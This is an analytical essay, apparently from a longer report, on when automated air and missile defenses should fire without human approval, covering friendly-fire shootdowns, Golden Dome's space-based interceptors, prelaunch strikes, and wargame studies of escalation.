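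Russian forces have mistaken crewed aircraft for Ukrainian drones. On October 1, 2026, a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter and killed its crew of three, according to pro-war Telegram channels cited in The Insider's *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (2026). The Su-35 has a pilot, so a person probably decided to fire. In March, air defenses near Kolomna killed the aviation blogger Pavel Koshkin and a passenger in an ultralight plane. Kyiv Post's *Russian Influencer Killed After Air Defenses Mistook his Plane for Ukrainian Drone* doesn't report whether the defenses fired automatically.

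The firing mode is also unknown for an older case, in which Russian air defenses hit an Azerbaijan Airlines jet on December 25, 2024. The crash killed 38 people. B92's *Kremlin admits catastrophe* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the two governments called the strike "unintentional."

On September 28, 2025, soldiers in Denmark fired 43 shots at a supposed drone over the Borris military camp, with no machine involved in choosing the target. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reported evidence that the soldiers may have been shooting at a passenger plane. Grimnes's *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (2026) reported that the head of the Danish army later admitted they had fired while a Widerøe airliner was passing.

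These incidents don't show that automatic fire is safer than human fire. Comparing them would require knowing how often each was used and how many aircraft were nearby, and militaries don't publish those figures.

### Equipment with people inside

US policy exempts automatic interception from senior review only when the target is materiel. An attacking bomber is equipment, but it carries a crew. On the most natural reading, the exemption still covers automatic fire at the bomber, because the weapon is aimed at the aircraft, even though a hit will probably kill the crew. If "materiel" were read to exclude anything with people inside, a warship would need senior review before automatically defending itself against the aircraft it was built to fight, which the Pentagon is unlikely to have intended.

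Even the stricter reading would not have protected the Tornado, because the limit applies to what a weapon is meant to select, and Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile. The directive deals with such mistakes elsewhere, by requiring designers to reduce the chance of "unintended engagements." The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not prevent these mistakes either, since a weapon designed to target only missiles can still hit a jet.

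Shooting down another state's crewed aircraft can escalate a conflict much as a counterstrike can. It kills people, who may not have been attacking anyone, and gives their government a reason to retaliate. On September 1, 1983, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people, including a US congressman. According to *Army of None*, the Soviets were still on alert for retaliation three weeks later, when Stanislav Petrov received the false warning of an American attack. A similar mistake by an automatic defense could make it much harder for people to decide how to respond to a later warning.

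Fear of retaliation can also lead air defense crews to fire by mistake. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* reports that the launcher's heading was off by 107 degrees, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. Iranian officials said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and fired without approval from headquarters.

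A state that loses an aircraft may not blame the state that shot it down. In September 2018, a Syrian missile aimed at Israeli jets hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane, killing 15. Russia blamed Israel and sent Syria more advanced air defenses.

None of these incidents led directly to a war. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Flight 655's victims, and Russia and Azerbaijan have agreed on compensation. Governments can settle such cases when they accept that the shot was a mistake. That would be harder during a standoff in which each side expects the other to attack.

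### Automatic fire against munitions only

One possible remedy is to let machines fire only at munitions and require a human decision for anything that might carry a crew. This would keep the benefit of automatic interception while treating aircraft more like the targets of a counterstrike. But a person or system must first tell munitions from crewed aircraft, and a rule that relied on the defender's label would have done little in the cases above.

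| Aircraft | What the defender took it for | Would the rule require a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Fighter jet | Yes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | No |
| Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | Cruise missile | No |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | No |
| Ultralight near Kolomna, 2026 | Drone | No |
| Mi-8 helicopter, 2026 | Drone | No |

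In six of the seven cases, the label would have allowed automatic fire. In the seventh, a person made the decision and still shot down the airliner.

Under a stricter rule, a machine could fire without human approval only at something moving in a way no crewed aircraft could, whatever its label. Such targets include a mortar round on a steep arc, a ballistic missile falling from space, and something crossing low over the sea at 900 m/s, about twice as fast as any crewed aircraft can fly at that height. These targets also leave a person the least time to decide. The Tornado, the Super Hornet and the airliners were all flying at ordinary aircraft speeds, so firing on any of them would have required human approval.

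The stricter rule works poorly against slow weapons. A subsonic cruise missile flies about as fast as a jet, and an attack drone can resemble a light plane. Ukraine has converted light planes into long-range drones. A ship's operator has time to approve shots at a few cruise missiles, but in the earlier example, one operator had time for only 14 of 20 arriving together. An attacker who knew the rule could send many slow weapons and keep the fast ones for later. The defender could switch to automatic fire during a large raid, but that is when friendly jets are most likely to be in the air.

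The rule would not have saved the F/A-18 either. If the radar shows a ballistic missile that isn't there, checking its speed and height can't reveal the mistake, and the interceptor may home in on something else when it arrives. Software could hold fire when a friendly aircraft is known to be near the predicted intercept point, as C-RAM does, but it would need the shared air picture that Patriot lacked.

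Where the rule does require a person's approval, that person needs some evidence that did not come from the computer. The British inquiry led to a recommendation that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, so that a crew whose transponder was not responding would know to use another procedure. Safe corridors for returning aircraft would also help, because a jet's position would then be evidence that it was friendly even if its transponder had failed. But an enemy who learned the route could send a cruise missile down it, so commanders would have to change the corridors often and make sure that every battery knew of the changes. That would have been difficult in 2003 with the battery that shot down the Tornado, which was still waiting for its radios.

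## Interception over enemy territory and attacks on launchers before they fire

Defenders normally intercept a missile near its target. To intercept it earlier, they have to reach farther out, eventually over the attacker's own country, where the interception can look a lot like a counterstrike. If they act before launch, they have to attack the missile on its launcher, with a crew beside it.

### How boost-phase interception works

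A ballistic missile's engines burn only for the first few minutes of its flight. *Boost-phase interception* means hitting the missile during that time, before it releases its warheads and decoys. One good system could in principle protect most of a continent, whichever city the missile was aimed at.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) calculates the timing for intercepting two North Korean intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds. Satellites would detect it with confidence about 45 seconds after launch, and computers would need another 20 seconds to estimate its course well enough to aim. An interceptor that leaves at 65 seconds would have to reach the missile by 285 seconds, or by 260 to protect Alaska as well. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. An interceptor could leave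 at 45 seconds and would have to reach it by 165.

ICBMs fired from North Korea at the United States fly over China, so an interceptor launched from a ship has to chase them from behind. In the physicists' model, a fast interceptor based off North Korea's coast could catch a Hwasong-15 bound for Boston only if it launched without any delay, and it could not catch a Hwasong-18 on the same course.

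Interceptors in orbit can come from any direction, but because they circle the earth, most of them are out of range of any given launch site at any moment. A defender therefore needs hundreds in orbit to keep one within range of a single site. The number depends on how much time each interceptor has to fly. Time spent deciding whether to fire reduces that flight time, so the defender needs more interceptors.

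The American Physical Society's study defines "decision time" as extra time to check whether a missile is an ICBM, some other missile or a trick, after the first estimate of its course. With no decision time, the system fires "almost automatically." The table gives the study's minimum estimates.

| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors for 1 missile, no decision time | 400 | 1,600 |
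| Interceptors for 1 missile, 30 seconds to decide | 500 | 3,600 |
| Interceptors for 10 missiles, no decision time | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Interceptors for 10 missiles, 30 seconds to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

A rough formula explains the increase. An interceptor's reach grows with its flight time, and the area it covers grows with the square of its reach. If a delay shortens the flight time from t₁ to t₂, the number of interceptors rises from N₁ to N₂, where

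N₂ / N₁ ≈ (t₁ / t₂)²

Against the Hwasong-15, a 30-second delay cuts an interceptor's flight time from 220 seconds to 190, so by the formula the defense needs about 34% more interceptors. The physicists' fuller calculation gives 38% for ten missiles. Against the Hwasong-18, the same delay cuts the flight time from 120 seconds to 90, and the formula gives 78% more. The study's figure is 125%, partly because an interceptor takes about 40 seconds to get up to speed.

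Allowing time for human judgment therefore costs money. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes an estimate of $22 million per interceptor satellite from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes costs for Congress. At that price, the 1,500 extra interceptors for ten Hwasong-15s would cost $33 billion, or $1.1 billion for each second of decision time. The 20,000 extra for ten Hwasong-18s would cost $440 billion. The government would have to keep replacing the satellites, which last only about five years in such low orbits. These figures are rough because the CBO assumed a somewhat different interceptor from the physicists, but they are large enough that officials looking for savings would notice them.

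Even with 30 seconds, an officer couldn't call Beijing, but could check whether a second satellite had also detected the launch and whether anyone had announced it. The officer could start these checks during the 15 or 20 seconds when the computers are still working out the course. The Joint Chiefs require positive direction from an authority the president has delegated, which would be hard to get in time unless that authority had given the order before the launch.

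Better technology might give people more time. The American Physical Society says improved sensors and machine learning could help estimate the missile's course faster, though nobody has measured by how much. At a 2025 missile defense conference, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton described AI fire control in which people mostly supervise, according to Defense One (2025). Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform* (2026) quoted a Pentagon official who expected AI to "rapidly present options to decision-makers." People remain involved in both descriptions, but it is unclear from either whether the interceptor would wait for a person's decision.

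### What a mistaken shot could hit

A rocket carrying a satellite looks much like an ICBM at first. According to Space War's *Missile Defense Strategy Not Feasible Warns American Physical Society Study*, the society had warned in a 2003 study that a defender might have to fire before knowing whether a launch was a space mission or an attack.

Harmless launches are common, and no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed ICBM at another. North Korea tested five ICBMs in 2023 and tried three times to put a satellite in orbit. A system set to fire at any large rocket leaving the country would have fired eight times that year, always by mistake. Software could rule out many launches by their direction, because North Korea sends its satellites south and an ICBM bound for the United States would go north. A missile test on a normal northern course would be harder to rule out. Kim Yo Jong, the sister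 of North Korea's leader, said in March 2023 that her country would treat shooting down its test missiles as a declaration of war.

To stop a North Korean missile, the United States might also have to fire several interceptors, or perhaps dozens, over China. The American Physical Society expects any that missed to come down in China or Russia. Chinese officers would see American weapons descending from orbit toward their country, and would have no more time to work out why than the Americans had before firing.

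Even a successful interception can be dangerous if it stops the missile's engines but leaves the warhead intact, because the warhead then falls short of its target and may still explode. A warhead from a North Korean missile could land in China, Russia, Canada or part of the United States. The physicists call this the "shortfall problem" and doubt that anyone can reliably time an interception to avoid it. They also point out that this would happen during a nuclear war, probably over thinly populated land, so a defender might reasonably accept it in place of a hit on Los Angeles, but people in the country underneath might disagree.

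The threshold model described earlier offers little help here because it requires comparing *B* and *C*, which nobody can do with confidence. Both are enormous, since waiting could lead to the destruction of a city and firing by mistake could start a war. The probability that the threat is real, *p*, is very low on an ordinary day and much higher in the middle of a nuclear crisis. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on when someone switches the system on.

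### Interceptors that can attack satellites

An interceptor fast enough to catch an ICBM can also hit a satellite. The American Physical Society judges that such weapons could reach every satellite, including those in high orbits that provide early warning of missile attack. A rule limiting the interceptors to rising missiles would be a software setting that other governments couldn't inspect.

China and Russia would therefore have a reason to attack the interceptors early, possibly while the United States was still putting them into orbit. A constellation built to stop North Korean missiles would also threaten Chinese missiles. The physicists warn that even a few interceptors presented as a test could lead other countries to put weapons in space. In Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which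 works on space security, says the United States would be "crossing a red line." Collisions and attacks in orbit would create debris that could damage satellites, which the United States depends on more than most countries do.

General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, has defended the program by saying that adversaries have already put interceptors in space. When TWZ asked for details, a spokesperson cited anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or the air, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. These can threaten American satellites, but they aren't orbiting missile interceptors.

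### Where Golden Dome stands in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defense, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in their boost phase. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) traces the idea of interceptors in orbit to at least 1961, when the Air Force began a program called BAMBI. The paper describes the present plan as more or less Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal from the Reagan years, with much cheaper rockets to launch it.

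No interceptors are in orbit yet. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total, and wants to demonstrate a first capability in 2028, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*. The companies pay for their own prototypes and compete for prizes at four stages. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, announced in August 2026 that the first stage had closed and that all 12 companies looked set to continue.

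The first gate covered designs and component tests. Flight tests will begin in 2027, and each team that passes the second gate will receive $126 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reported that the program plans interceptions for June 2029, so the 2028 demonstration may not include one. Guetlein will decide on production only after all four gates. He told lawmakers that "we will not go into production" if boost-phase interceptors in space proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

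Space-based interceptors may well prove unaffordable. Guetlein estimates that the whole program will cost $185 billion over ten years. The CBO, working from the president's order because the Pentagon hadn't released a design, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That includes 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough for two shots at each of ten ICBMs fired together. Without any in space, the CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion. Lair and his coauthors found that the fleet would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat they modeled. They also concluded that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

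In November 2026, Senate appropriators cut deeply into a $17 billion request for Golden Dome (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The administration had been counting on a special budget bill for most of the program's new money, and the Republican-led committee said this reliance threatened the program. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said the same week that work was continuing with fiscal 2026 money (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

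Guetlein's office is concentrating on a first stage, due by 2028, that connects existing defenses against a rogue state or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. The Pentagon therefore has several years to decide whether an interceptor in orbit should wait for a person's approval before it intercepts a missile.

### The Anthropic dispute

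A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already raised that question. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wanted permission for all lawful uses.

Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to let Claude help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of Anthropic's proposed contract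 language would have allowed missile defense.

The accounts differ on other details. Albergotti dated the exchange to early December 2025. A defense official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* placed it in January and described the weapon as an ICBM. In the official's account, Amodei's answer amounted to "call us and we'd work it out." No recording or transcript has established what Amodei said.

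At a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on February 24, 2026, Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop its restrictions. Amodei refused, writing that today's leading AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company said it would sue.

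SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a March podcast in which Michael gave his side. He argued that Golden Dome might have only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and that a human operator might be unable to identify the target. He considered automatic fire low-risk in this case because the interception would happen in space and the target would be a weapon already attacking the United States. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

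The laser is an easy case, and the Pentagon's directive already exempts such weapons from senior review if operators can stop them. The argument about space works for a missile that is halfway to the United States and far above anyone's territory. It is much weaker for one that has just left its launcher, because the interceptor may come down in China and the rocket may be carrying a satellite. Golden Dome includes plans to intercept missiles at both stages.

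The two sides were close on the principle. By Michael's own account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and then for a drone swarm. He objected that "exceptions doesn't work" because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. The Pentagon's directive also works through exemptions, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking a supplier. Michael had a fair point about who should control the list of exceptions. Amodei also had a fair point about reliability, and a contract allowing every lawful use wouldn't make the software more reliable.

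Even the Pentagon's version of Amodei's answer supports settling such questions before an attack, because nobody can negotiate a contract or write rules of engagement in 90 seconds. The published accounts leave out what Claude would have contributed. Phalanx and Patriot already track and engage missiles with specialized software, and it isn't obvious that a general-purpose language model would do this better.

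The Pentagon wanted automatic interception but kept decisions about nuclear retaliation with people. During the dispute, a senior defense official told reporters that a human would remain "in the loop" for every decision to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy under consideration would hand that decision to AI.

### Missiles on their launchers in Yemen

Within days of the first strikes on Yemen in January 2024, American forces began destroying Houthi missiles before launch. On January 16 they hit four anti-ship ballistic missiles that CENTCOM said the Houthis had prepared to fire. The next night they struck 14 more that were loaded on launchers. CENTCOM said the Houthis could have fired them at any time and called the strikes self-defense.

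An attack on a launcher before it fires, or *prelaunch strike*, is neither interception nor counterstrike in the usual sense, because the enemy has not fired yet. The target is a munition, as in interception, but it is on enemy territory with soldiers nearby, and the attacker has to infer that they are about to fire. Radar cannot track a missile that has not been launched, so the evidence comes from cameras, intercepted messages and the enemy's recent actions.

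In Yemen that evidence was fairly strong, because the Houthis had been firing at ships for two months. Waiting was also dangerous. On January 30 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. The same picture of a missile on a launcher would justify much less during a standoff between two countries that weren't fighting, because the missile might be there for an exercise or a bluff.

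An officer can usually decide in time whether to approve a strike on a launcher. A Tomahawk cruise missile flying at 880 km/h takes about 14 minutes to cover 200 km, so a 30-second approval adds little delay. An armed drone already overhead can strike much sooner, but its camera shows the officer the launcher and anyone beside it. If the launcher's crew fires during the review, the ship can still try to intercept the incoming weapon.

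Self-defense can cover more and more targets. On January 31, US forces destroyed a Houthi surface-to-air missile on the ground because it threatened American aircraft. To the Houthis, that missile was air defense. An automatic system allowed to fire at anything about to threaten American forces could therefore attack the other side's defenses while protecting American planes.

### Japan's counterstrike capability

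Japan's constitution renounces war, and for decades the country relied on the United States to attack anyone who attacked it. In December 2022 the government decided to acquire what it calls a "counterstrike capability," meaning weapons that can hit missile sites and other military targets in an enemy's territory. It has ordered up to 400 Tomahawks and developed a longer-range version of its own Type 12 missile.

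The legal argument goes back to 1956, when Prime Minister Ichiro Hatoyama's government told parliament that the constitution couldn't require Japan to sit and wait for destruction. It said that striking a missile base would be self-defense if Japan had no other way to stop an attack. The present rules set three conditions: an armed attack on Japan, or on a close partner if that attack threatens Japan's survival; no other suitable means of stopping it; and no more force than necessary.

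The government says that preemptive strikes remain illegal, but Japan doesn't have to wait for a missile to land, because an attack counts as having begun once the enemy starts to carry it out. In 2003 Shigeru Ishiba, then head of the defense agency, gave the example of an enemy that announces it will reduce Tokyo to ashes and begins to fuel a missile. That sign is disappearing, since solid-fuel missiles such as the Hwasong-18 don't need fueling before launch. Japanese leaders would have to judge from weaker evidence, or wait until the first missile was in the air.

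Japanese law treats interception differently from counterstrikes. The defense minister can order the destruction of an incoming ballistic missile with the prime minister's approval, or issue the order in advance under procedures the prime minister has approved. The law allows this over Japan and the high seas, but not over another country. A counterstrike requires a decision at the top of the government and, except in an emergency, parliament's prior approval. Japan has therefore written much of the principle into law, though for reasons that have little to do with AI.

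A Tomahawk needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 km, so automating the order to fire instead of leaving it to a person would save almost no time. At that range, a Tomahawk can't stop a missile that is about to launch and would probably miss a launcher truck that had just fired. It is more useful against fixed sites and stores of missiles that an enemy could use later.

### Drones that attack air-defense radars

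Companies sell anti-radiation drones such as the Harpy, which home in on radar signals, for attacking air defenses. But a government could describe the same drones as protection for its aircraft, because the enemy can't aim its missiles without the radar. The radar has a crew close by and is usually on enemy territory. The crew may not have fired at anyone, since a radar transmits even when it is only monitoring the sky.

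Fighting between India and Pakistan showed how serious such attacks can be. On May 8, 2025, during four days of fighting, India said it had struck Pakistani air-defense radars, including one at Lahore, in reply to Pakistani drones and missiles. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 of India's Harops, related Israeli drones that send video to an operator. India said its response matched Pakistan's attack in kind and intensity. But a country that loses its radars can't tell whether bombers are coming next, and these two countries have nuclear weapons. The fighting spread to air bases before a ceasefire on May 10.

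A person could often decide in time whether a drone should attack a radar. At 200 km/h, a drone takes three minutes to reach a radar 10 km away, and it can circle for hours beforehand. But an enemy with good air defenses will probably jam the link to the operator, and a drone that needs approval would then have to break off. This is an argument for letting the drone attack without approval, but it doesn't make the attack any more defensive.

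### Interceptors that cross a border

Ordinary air-defense missiles sometimes land in another country, where they can look like an attack and draw a counterstrike. On April 22, 2021, Syria fired one at Israeli aircraft. It missed, kept flying and came down in southern Israel, about 30 km from the nuclear reactor at Dimona. Israel said Syria hadn't aimed at the reactor, but still attacked the battery that had fired the missile and others nearby.

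In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Early news reports blamed Russia, which raised the possibility of a clash with NATO. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defense missile. They had hours to compare radar tracks and wreckage, and they were not committed to an automatic reply.

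Poland and Ukraine later discussed having Polish batteries shoot down Russian missiles over western Ukraine before they reached the border. NATO's leaders objected, fearing that this would bring the alliance into the war, even though the batteries would target only missiles, over a country that wanted the help. A cruise missile 100 km from the border and flying at 800 km/h needs more than seven minutes to reach it, so an officer would normally have time to approve the shot. The decision to join Ukraine's defense would matter far more than whether each interceptor was fired automatically or with an officer's approval.

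### A test of target, place and timing

These cases suggest three questions to ask before letting a weapon fire on its own:

- **Target:** Is it a munition or drone, with nobody inside or beside it?
- **Place:** Will the shot and its wreckage stay over the defender's land, open sea or a country that has agreed?
- **Timing:** Has the attacker already fired the munition, and is it still on its way?

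If all three answers are yes, automatic fire is usually defensible. If any answer is no, a person should approve the shot.

| Case | Target | Place | Timing | Can a person decide in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket falling on a base | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Polish shot at a missile over Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Boost-phase shot at a North Korean ICBM | Yes, if identified correctly | No | Yes | Barely, at great expense |
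| Houthi missile on its launcher | No | No | No | Usually |
| Drone attack on a radar | No | No | No | Usually, if the link works |
| Japanese strike on a missile base | No | No | No | Yes |

The test can't correct a wrong identification. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado would have passed it, since the computer reported an incoming missile. For the attacks in the last three rows, the test requires only that a person order them. It doesn't forbid them, and they may be lawful and sensible.

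Boost-phase interception is the only case in the table where the test requires human authorization and there is almost no time for it. A president could arm the interceptors for a single region during a crisis and let them fire automatically there, which would prevent accidents when there is no crisis. But while the interceptors were armed, an adversary could launch a cheap decoy rocket on a northern course, and the United States might fire dozens of interceptors over China at a target that no person had checked.

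The other choice is to accept a weaker defense. By the American Physical Society's figures, 4,000 interceptors could engage ten Hwasong-15s if they were launched automatically, but about seven if a person had 30 seconds to decide. With the same 30 seconds, a defense built to engage ten Hwasong-18s could engage about four.

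## What wargames and experiments show about automated defense and escalation

If automatic interception is fairly safe and automatic counterstrikes are dangerous, a crisis should go differently depending on which one a country automates. Real crises are a poor test of this because governments rarely disclose whether a weapon was in automatic mode, and nobody can rerun a crisis with a different setting. In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders in a fictional conflict, and the designers can change one feature and run the game again. None of the games and surveys below compares automatic interception with automatic counterstrikes, but several test parts of the argument.

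### RAND's game around the Senkaku Islands

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China dominates the region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance its power, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

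They concluded that they could. According to RAND, the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the game. But a move-by-move account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives little reason to blame missile defense:

1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect, because the carrier wasn't very modern.
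2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defenses to fully autonomous, and China simply watched.
3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
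5. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties despite their defenses and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

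When the allies switched on automatic interception, there was nothing to intercept, so the game provides little evidence of how it performs under attack. RAND found that the players chose different levels of autonomy partly to signal resolve, though in this case China didn't respond.

Sinking the submarine did far more to widen the war. Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that "it was a different game after that." According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the allies sank the submarine because they had decided China's behavior was unacceptable. If so, people chose to respond to the loss of uncrewed aircraft by killing a crew. Machines had contributed to the escalation earlier, through a blockade that the other side couldn't interpret, but human approval did not prevent the most important escalation in the game.

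RAND concluded more broadly that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are in harm's way, as on the allied side, and most likely when machines decide and people are in harm's way, as on China's. The allies' approach also let China take the initiative. RAND's conclusion about escalation is plausible, but one game can't establish it, because the two sides differed in their aims as well as in their use of machines.

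### The Hoover Institution's Taiwan crisis

For several years, Jacquelyn Schneider's wargaming group at Stanford University's Hoover Institution has run a game about an AI defense system that misfires. The institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a briefing for players on the American side, describes Chinese militia boats crowding around a damaged US destroyer near Taiwan and firing at a helicopter but missing. The American commander holds fire, then asks to switch on a new system that connects the defenses of every ship in the group, distinguishes friend from foe and prioritizes targets.

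The system can fire on its own or wait for a person's final decision. Firing on its own makes it 25% to 30% more effective, because it can engage targets faster. The players advise a president who wants above all to protect American lives, then to limit damage to the ships, and then to avoid escalation.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) reported results from 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy and its crew's training, and each team recommended rules for using it. In the second round, every team learned that the president had switched the system on, whatever the team had advised, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

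China's attitude affected what the teams did, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This would be alarming if it meant that experts don't care how often an automatic weapon is wrong. The study was too small to show that, however. Suppose about half of the teams choose some option. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in that share, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many teams in each group:

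n = 3.9 / d²

If the 48 teams were split evenly, 24 had an accurate system and 24 an inaccurate one, so *d* is about 0.4. The study might easily have missed an increase in support for automatic fire from 30% to 60% due to better accuracy.

Teams that took de-escalatory steps in the first round still had a 65% chance of taking aggressive ones after the misfire, even though the weapon was their own side's. For teams that were aggressive in the first round, the chance was 94%. Since every team had a misfire, these figures don't measure how much of the aggression it caused.

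The journalist Joshua Keating played a version of the game in the fall of 2025 with Washington staffers and China specialists, this time advising China's president. Keating (2026) writes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that the Chinese fleet's AI in the game had reached 95% accuracy in tests. If that means one wrong judgment in 20, the AI would misjudge, on average, three of 60 boats and aircraft surrounding a fleet. Keating's group switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire.

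A few days later, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some people aboard. US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence indicated that President Trump was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan. Every group in the session had chosen to require human approval, and all of them kept that setting as the crisis worsened.

Keating makes clear that the game's events were scripted, so they are not evidence that automated defenses push crises toward war. The game showed how the players would react to a misfire but did not measure how likely one is. It also can't show whether human approval helps, because the system fired even though the players had required approval. Such a failure is possible, since in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003, a step meant to prevent accidental launches caused one. But a fair test of human approval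 has to include cases where it can prevent a launch.

The bigger problem for deciding where to require human approval is that players had only one setting for the AI, which controlled all of the fleet's defenses and could fire at ships as well as missiles. Players couldn't let it shoot down missiles automatically while requiring approval for anything aimed at a crew. A misfire at a ship that hasn't attacked kills people and gives their government a reason to respond, as a mistaken counterstrike does, even though it is neither an interception nor a counterstrike.

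### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), 28 people with military experience formed seven teams and had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, used a missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Only the aircraft differed between games. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small plane, and that its crew of four had died.

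All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One officer summed up a team's view by saying, "We are not going to war over a Predator." One of the teams that lost a crew chose to bomb a single missile site, the kind of limited counterstrike a government might order after a real attack.

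The result is unlikely to be luck, even with a sample of only seven teams. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site that had fired. On average, they chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference. Russia's behavior in 2015 fits the pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet the next month.

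These are the best experimental results in favor of limiting automatic fire to incoming munitions. An interceptor usually destroys something with nobody inside, as Katunia's missile did when it hit the Predator, while a counterstrike may kill the people who launched the attack. Losing an attack drone should provoke even less anger, since whoever sent it never expected it back. But Lin-Greenberg varied the target and not how Katunia decided to fire. The games therefore support treating interception and counterstrikes differently, but they do not show that a counterstrike becomes more dangerous when a machine orders it.

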